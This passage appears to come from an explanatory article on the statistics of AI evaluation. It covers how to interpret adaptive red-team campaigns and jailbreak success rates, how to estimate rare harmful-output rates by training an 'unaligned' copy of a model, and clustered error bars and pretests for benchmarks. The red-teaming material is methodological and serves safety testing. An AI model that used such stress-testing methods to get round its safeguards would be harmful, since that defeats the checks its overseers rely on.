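Software testers have the same problem. Many automated tools generate new inputs from those that looked promising earlier, so the outcomes aren't i.i.d., as *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out. The chance of discovering a particular error increases during the search, which *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls adaptive bias. They developed estimators that allow for this bias, to help engineers decide when to stop. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware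 Residual Risk Analysis*, define residual risk after a search that has found no bugs as the chance that the next test input triggers one. The equivalent for a red team is the chance that the tester's next prompt works, which can differ greatly from the success rate among prompts that users send.

Adaptive choice is less of a problem if the tester uses it only to decide how often to repeat each prompt in a fixed set. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimate a separate rate for each prompt and send the next request where they expect it to reduce the uncertainty most. Suppose one prompt out of 100 produces a harmful response 98% of the time and the others never do. If the tester sends half of the requests to that prompt, 49% of the responses will be harmful. Averaging the 100 separate rates gives the correct figure for the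 set, just under 1%.

Kher and colleagues found a similar contrast when they tested GPT-4o mini on 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench. The model refused most of them more than 95% of the time. But with 90% probability, there was at least one prompt that it refused less than 2% of the time.

### What a search can estimate

An adaptive search estimates whether a tester can find a failure with a given amount of effort. The result depends on the tester's skill, the number of attempts and the rule for counting a success, as well as on the model.

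Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a study that reported success rates of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another. For the first method, the researchers collected 392 responses to each harmful request and judged the most promising one. For the other, they judged a single response. If each response has just a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is

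1 − 0.99³⁹² = 0.98.

Much of the gap could therefore come from the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the two figures estimate different quantities, so comparing them can't show which method is better.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* argues that a whole adaptive campaign counts as one trial. An expert who sends 300 prompts, choosing each based on the last, has run one trial. If the campaign finds nothing, the 95% upper bound on the chance that another such campaign would succeed is 95%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent trials would give. After five independent campaigns with no success, the bound is 45%.

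A single failed campaign can still be strong evidence that a model is acceptable if the campaign would probably have broken an unsafe one. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. Finding nothing is nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one. A benchmark of fixed prompts would need about 4,400 prompts with no successes to give equally strong evidence that the harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But if the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, even five failed campaigns provide slightly less evidence than one did before. To measure these success rates, the developer has to run the same kind of campaign on models already known to be unsafe or acceptable.

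A successful search proves that the model can fail, but it doesn't show how often, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They estimate the rate for a fixed prompt by importance sampling. They train a modified copy of the model to produce the rare response more often, then weight each sample by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. If 20% of the copy's responses are harmful and each is a million times less likely under the original, the original's rate is 0.2/1,000,000, or one in five million.

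Yang and colleagues tested this on two small models, GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, using harmless events with known probabilities as low as one in a billion. For one family of events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, counting the work of training the copy. It works because the computer can calculate how much the search changed each response's probability, which few human red teams could do for their prompts.

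Even a precise success rate for one prompt doesn't give the rate over a population of prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the harmful prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The harmful prompts might still resemble those that real attackers use, but according to the paper, there is no known large public collection of real attacks to check this against. Without one, a developer can bound the success rate for more prompts written in the same way, but has little basis for extending that bound to real attacks.

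## Should a test decide which error bar to report?

A developer might report the usual i.i.d. interval if a cluster test does not reject, and the wider clustered interval if it does. Statisticians call this test a pretest because its result decides how to do the main analysis. The 95% intervals chosen this way can miss the true value much more than 5% of the time.

This example uses the earlier benchmark of 500 items, 50 from each of ten sources, with ρ = 0.02, and assumes that a repetition would draw new sources. The calculations below are approximate and treat the sources' accuracies as normally distributed.

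1. The design effect is 1.98, so the true standard error is 2.9 points. The i.i.d. interval of ±4.0 points is only 1.39 true standard errors to either side, which gives a coverage of about 84%.
2. A 5% cluster test rejects in about 49% of repetitions and passes in the other 51%.
3. Whether the test passes says almost nothing about whether the score came out too high or too low. In the runs that pass, the i.i.d. interval therefore still has a coverage of about 84%.
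4. In the runs that fail, the developer multiplies the clustered standard error by 2.26, the t value for ten clusters. The test rejects when the sources happen to look unusually different, so these intervals are long, about ±7.6 points on average, and their coverage is about 99%.
5. Overall coverage is 0.51 × 84% + 0.49 × 99%, or about 91%.

Coverage is worst when the test passes, which is also when the developer is most likely to tell readers that the items look independent. The reported error bar also jumps at the cutoff, from ±4.0 points when F is just below 1.90 to about ±6.3 when F is just above it.

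A less strict pretest does better, because it misses fewer clusters. The table gives approximate coverage for the same benchmark.

| Procedure | Coverage if ρ = 0 | Coverage if ρ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the i.i.d. interval | 95% | 84% |
| Cluster test at the 5% level first | 95% | 91% |
| Cluster test at the 20% level first | 96% | 94% |
| Cluster test at the 50% level first | 97% | 95% |
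| Always use the clustered interval | 95% | 95% |

Always clustering, without testing first, has little downside here. If the sources make no difference, the clustered interval averages ±4.5 points instead of ±4.0. With only ten sources, though, its width varies a lot, and in nine runs out of ten it would fall between ±2.8 and ±6.4. The 95% in the last row also depends on the sources being equal in size.

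### What statisticians have found about pretests

In their guide to clustered standard errors, MacKinnon and colleagues warn that a pretest inevitably produces too many false positives when large clusters matter and the test fails to detect them. In *Testing for the appropriate level of clustering in linear regression models*, MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2023) simulated this problem with 12 large clusters. Intervals chosen by a pretest covered the true value slightly too often when the clusters made no difference and not often enough when they made a moderate difference. The shortfall was much larger with a 5% pretest than with a 20% one. They still prefer the 20% pretest to always clustering, because its standard errors were much more accurate when there was little clustering and nearly as accurate otherwise.

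*The impact of a Hausman pretest on the coverage probability* (2015) is less favourable to a related procedure, which uses a pretest to choose between two models for grouped data. It reports that the usual small significance level can push minimum coverage far below the nominal figure, and that a 50% level brings it much closer. Even at the 50% level, always using the model with the weaker assumptions gave shorter intervals than pretesting did for the same minimum coverage.

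Most of the older work concerns a different assumption, that the data are normally distributed. In *To test or not to test*, Rochon, Gondan and Kieser (2012) compared two groups with a t test if both passed a test for normality, and with a rank-based test otherwise. With 30 strongly skewed observations per group and a normality test at the 10% level, the t test gave false positives in 17.0% of the data sets that passed, compared with 4.7% of data sets when there was no pretest. The error rate of the whole procedure stayed acceptable, partly because skewed samples of that size seldom passed. In the example with ten sources, half the runs pass, so errors among them have a large effect on the overall error rate.

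A pretest can cause trouble even when the assumption it checks is true. In *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019), the statistician Christian Hennig describes a "goodness-of-fit paradox", in which data that have passed a test of a model no longer follow that model exactly, because the test has removed the samples that looked unusual. The philosopher Deborah Mayo replies that this is harmless if the test's result is independent of the main question. Hennig agrees but says most tests don't meet that condition exactly.

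A 5% permutation test rejects about 5% of the arrangements of exchangeable scores, however many answers are right. Passing the test is therefore almost independent of the total score, and the i.i.d. interval keeps its coverage if the items really are independent. The loss of coverage in the worked example comes entirely from clusters that the test misses.

Kang and Seo acknowledge the same weakness in their own method. They use a test of exchangeability to choose between shuffling single observations and shuffling blocks. Either shuffle gives an exact test under its own assumptions if the analyst chooses it in advance, but they haven't proved that the resulting test keeps its error rate when the choice depends on the data. In three of their four simulated settings without a real change, the full procedure rejected in 4.3% to 5.5% of runs at the 5% level. In the fourth it rejected in 9.0%,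 compared with 6.5% for blocks of a fixed length. The standard error on the 9.0% is two percentage points, so the gap could be due to chance. They worry more that a departure from exchangeability that the first test can't detect distorts the error rate by an amount that test can't bound.

### Reasons to run the test anyway

Shamsudheen and Hennig (2023), in *Should We Test the Model Assumptions Before Running a Model-based Test?*, argue that critics of pretesting should more often ask how well the whole procedure performs compared with using either method every time, since no model is exactly true. In one of their simulations, with mildly skewed data, using a pretest to choose between a t test and a rank test missed 7.4% of real differences, compared with 8.7% for the t test alone and 7.8% for the rank test alone. The false-positive rate with the pretest was 5.3% instead of 5%. They also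 note that checking the assumptions on separate data avoids some of the problems with pretesting. For a benchmark, earlier models' results on the same items could serve as that data, although they are not fully independent of the new model's results.

For a benchmark developer, the best reason to run a test is to find mistakes. Shuffling 500 scores a few thousand times takes seconds and needs no new model calls. Suppose the evaluation software crashes near the end of a run and marks the last 40 answers wrong, so a model that should score 70% scores about 64%. After 460 items, the model has about 26 more right answers than it would if they were spread evenly through the run. In shuffled files the largest deviation rarely reaches 14, so a test based on the largest cumulative deviation will almost certainly reject exchangeability.

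The right response to that rejection is to fix the software and run the 40 items again, because a wider error bar would still be centred on the wrong value. If the cause is a sorted file, the developer can leave the error bar alone and warn users not to run only the first hundred items. If the cause is drift in the service, the developer may have to repeat the run. A test is useful here because it prompts someone to look for the cause, even if the developer doesn't use it to choose which error bar to report.

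### An interval for ρ

A developer can replace the yes-or-no result with a range of plausible values for ρ. As an earlier section showed, F should be about (1 + (m − 1)ρ)/(1 − ρ). Call this ratio θ. If we divide the observed F by the true θ, the result approximately follows the F distribution for unclustered data. The 95% upper limit for θ is therefore the observed F divided by the value that unclustered data fall below 5% of the time. Solving for ρ gives

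ρ = (θ − 1)/(θ + m − 1).

With ten sources of 50 items, unclustered data give an F below 0.37 about 5% of the time. If the observed F is 1.5, the upper limit for θ is 1.5/0.37, or about 4.1, and the upper limit for ρ is 0.058, so the design effect could be as high as 3.8. The table compares this benchmark with a 100-passage benchmark that has the same F.

| | 10 sources of 50 items | 100 passages of 5 items |
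|---|---|---|
| Observed F | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Result of a 5% cluster test | Passes | Rejects |
| Best estimate of ρ | 0.010 | 0.091 |
| 95% upper limit for ρ | 0.058 | 0.16 |
| Error bar at the best estimate | ±4.9 points | ±4.7 points |
| Error bar at the upper limit | ±7.9 points | ±5.2 points |

The benchmark that passes the test might need an error bar twice as wide, because its ten sources give too little information for the test to reject exchangeability or for the developer to rule out a large design effect.

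Reporting the error bar at the upper limit is cautious. With ten sources, its coverage is about 99%, so it is wider than a 95% interval needs to be. The clustered interval with the t multiplier would be about ±5.7 points here and has roughly 95% coverage. The wider interval makes more sense when a decision depends on the true score not being much lower than reported, as with a safety threshold. A developer could also report both intervals and the range for ρ.

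If a benchmark has too few sources to estimate ρ, the estimate has to come from elsewhere, such as a pilot. Medical researchers do this routinely. *Psychosocial interventions for preventing PTSD in children exposed to war* is a plan for a review of trials that often randomise whole classrooms. If a trial's intraclass correlation is missing, the reviewers will ask the trial's authors for it, then look for one in the closest matching studies. If they find none, they will try a range of values.

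### Choosing the clusters before seeing the scores

Researchers can avoid the pretest by choosing clusters from the record of how the benchmark was made. Kahan and Morris (2013), in *Assessing potential sources of clustering in individually randomised trials*, recommend this approach for medical trials. They warn that using a trial's own data to decide whether to allow for clustering works poorly, and advise researchers to assume that the correlation within clusters isn't zero unless they have good evidence that it is.

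Kahan and Morris give the example of a trial of rehabilitation classes after back surgery, with 338 patients from seven hospitals. Patients at the same hospital may recover similarly, but the researchers did not use hospitals when they assigned the treatment, so the analysis could ignore hospitals and still have the right error rate. It could not ignore the classes, because only the treated patients attended them and some classes may have been better than others. Kahan and Morris could work this out from the trial's design, before any patient had a result. In their simulations, ignoring clusters like the classes produced false-positive rates above 20% in some cases.

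Abadie and colleagues go further and call it futile to compare standard errors with and without clustering to decide which to report. A test can also give different answers for different effects estimated from the same data. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb applied their test to a Tennessee experiment on class size, with 3,989 pupils in 75 schools. In one version of the analysis, it favoured clustering by school for the effect of a small class but by classroom for the effect of a teacher's aide.

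A benchmark's designer can write down how the items will be grouped before running any model, for example, "a new edition would use new passages and the same five subjects, so we cluster by passage". If two groupings are still plausible, MacKinnon and colleagues suggest reporting an interval for each. Readers can then see whether the choice matters.

### The largest ρ a conclusion can survive

Readers often care less about the exact error bar than about a conclusion, such as that one model is better than another. In that case, the developer can work out how large ρ would have to be to overturn the conclusion.

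Suppose models A and B take the same 500 questions, five on each of 100 passages. Only A is right on 65 questions, only B is right on 35, and they get the same result on the rest. A leads by 30 questions, or 6 points, and the i.i.d. standard error of the lead is 2 points. The lead stays significant at the 5% level as long as

6 > 1.96 × 2 × √(1 + 4ρ).

Dividing by 3.92 and squaring gives 1 + 4ρ < 2.34, so ρ must be below about 0.34. In general, for a lead D with an i.i.d. standard error SE in clusters of m items,

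largest tolerable ρ = [(D / (1.96 × SE))² − 1] / (m − 1).

Here ρ applies to the difference between the two models' scores on each question, which is 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. Published values such as Qiu's apply to a single model's scores. Passages that are hard for both models raise ρ for each model's scores, but this effect partly cancels in the difference, so the developer should calculate ρ from the differences.

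The same lead is much more fragile when the clusters are large:

| Items per cluster | Largest ρ at which the 6-point lead is still significant |
|---|---|
| 2 | Any value |
| 5 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 0.027 |

The size of the lead also matters. A 4-point lead with the same standard error is significant if the items are independent, but if they come in clusters of five, it stays significant only up to ρ = 0.01.

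The developer can compare the tolerable ρ with the interval for ρ. A test result alone would be misleading in both of the following cases. If the differences on the 100 passages give F = 2, a cluster test rejects decisively, but the upper limit for ρ is about 0.24. Even at that limit, the 95% interval for A's lead would be 0.5 to 11.5 points, which excludes zero. If the 500 questions came from ten sources instead and gave F = 1, the test would find no sign of clustering, but the upper limit for ρ would be 0.033, above the 0.027 that the lead can tolerate.

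The same reasoning works for a factor shared by the whole benchmark, such as the prompt template. The lead stays significant until its variance reaches (6/1.96)², or 9.4 squared points. Sampling accounts for 4 of these, leaving 5.4 for the template. The lead therefore stays significant if the standard deviation of the lead across templates is no more than about 2.3 points. Rerunning both models with a few other templates would give some idea of this standard deviation.

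Engineers who assess software reliability use a similar check. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) advises an assessor who doubts that tests are independent to repeat the calculation with a slightly more general model that allows dependence. The doubt doesn't matter much if confidence in the software hardly changes, but if confidence drops, the assessor should be wary of the original claim.

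### What a benchmark's publisher can record

These calculations need information that only the people who built the benchmark or ran the models have. The Tennessee data did not identify the pupils' classrooms, so MacKinnon and colleagues had to reconstruct the classes from details such as each teacher's experience and highest degree. They may have merged two classes whose teachers had the same recorded details. A publisher can spare users this guesswork by releasing four things.

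| Record | Contents | What users can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Source labels | The passage, template, repository, author or seed question behind each item | Calculate clustered standard errors and an interval for ρ |
| Documented shuffle | The original position of each item, the random seed and the shuffling code | Run a representative subset, use contamination tests that need a random order, and still examine the original order |
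| Sampling plan | The pool of candidates, the selection rule, any quotas and the reasons for removing items | Decide which groups a new edition would redraw |
| Per-item results | The score, model version, template, attempt number and start time of each answer | Compare models item by item, check for drift and estimate ρ for later evaluations |

Most evaluation software already produces much of the last row. Chandrahas's library takes a table with an item identifier, a model name and a score, plus optional columns for the subset and the attempt number. A publisher would need to add the source label, the template and the start time of each request, because a single date for the whole run can't show whether accuracy fell during a busy hour.

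Qiu's SWE-bench pilot relied entirely on public per-task results, which shows how useful such records are. Chandrahas had no such results for the MMLU comparison, and points out that a paired test on the real answers might have separated some of the models that looked tied.
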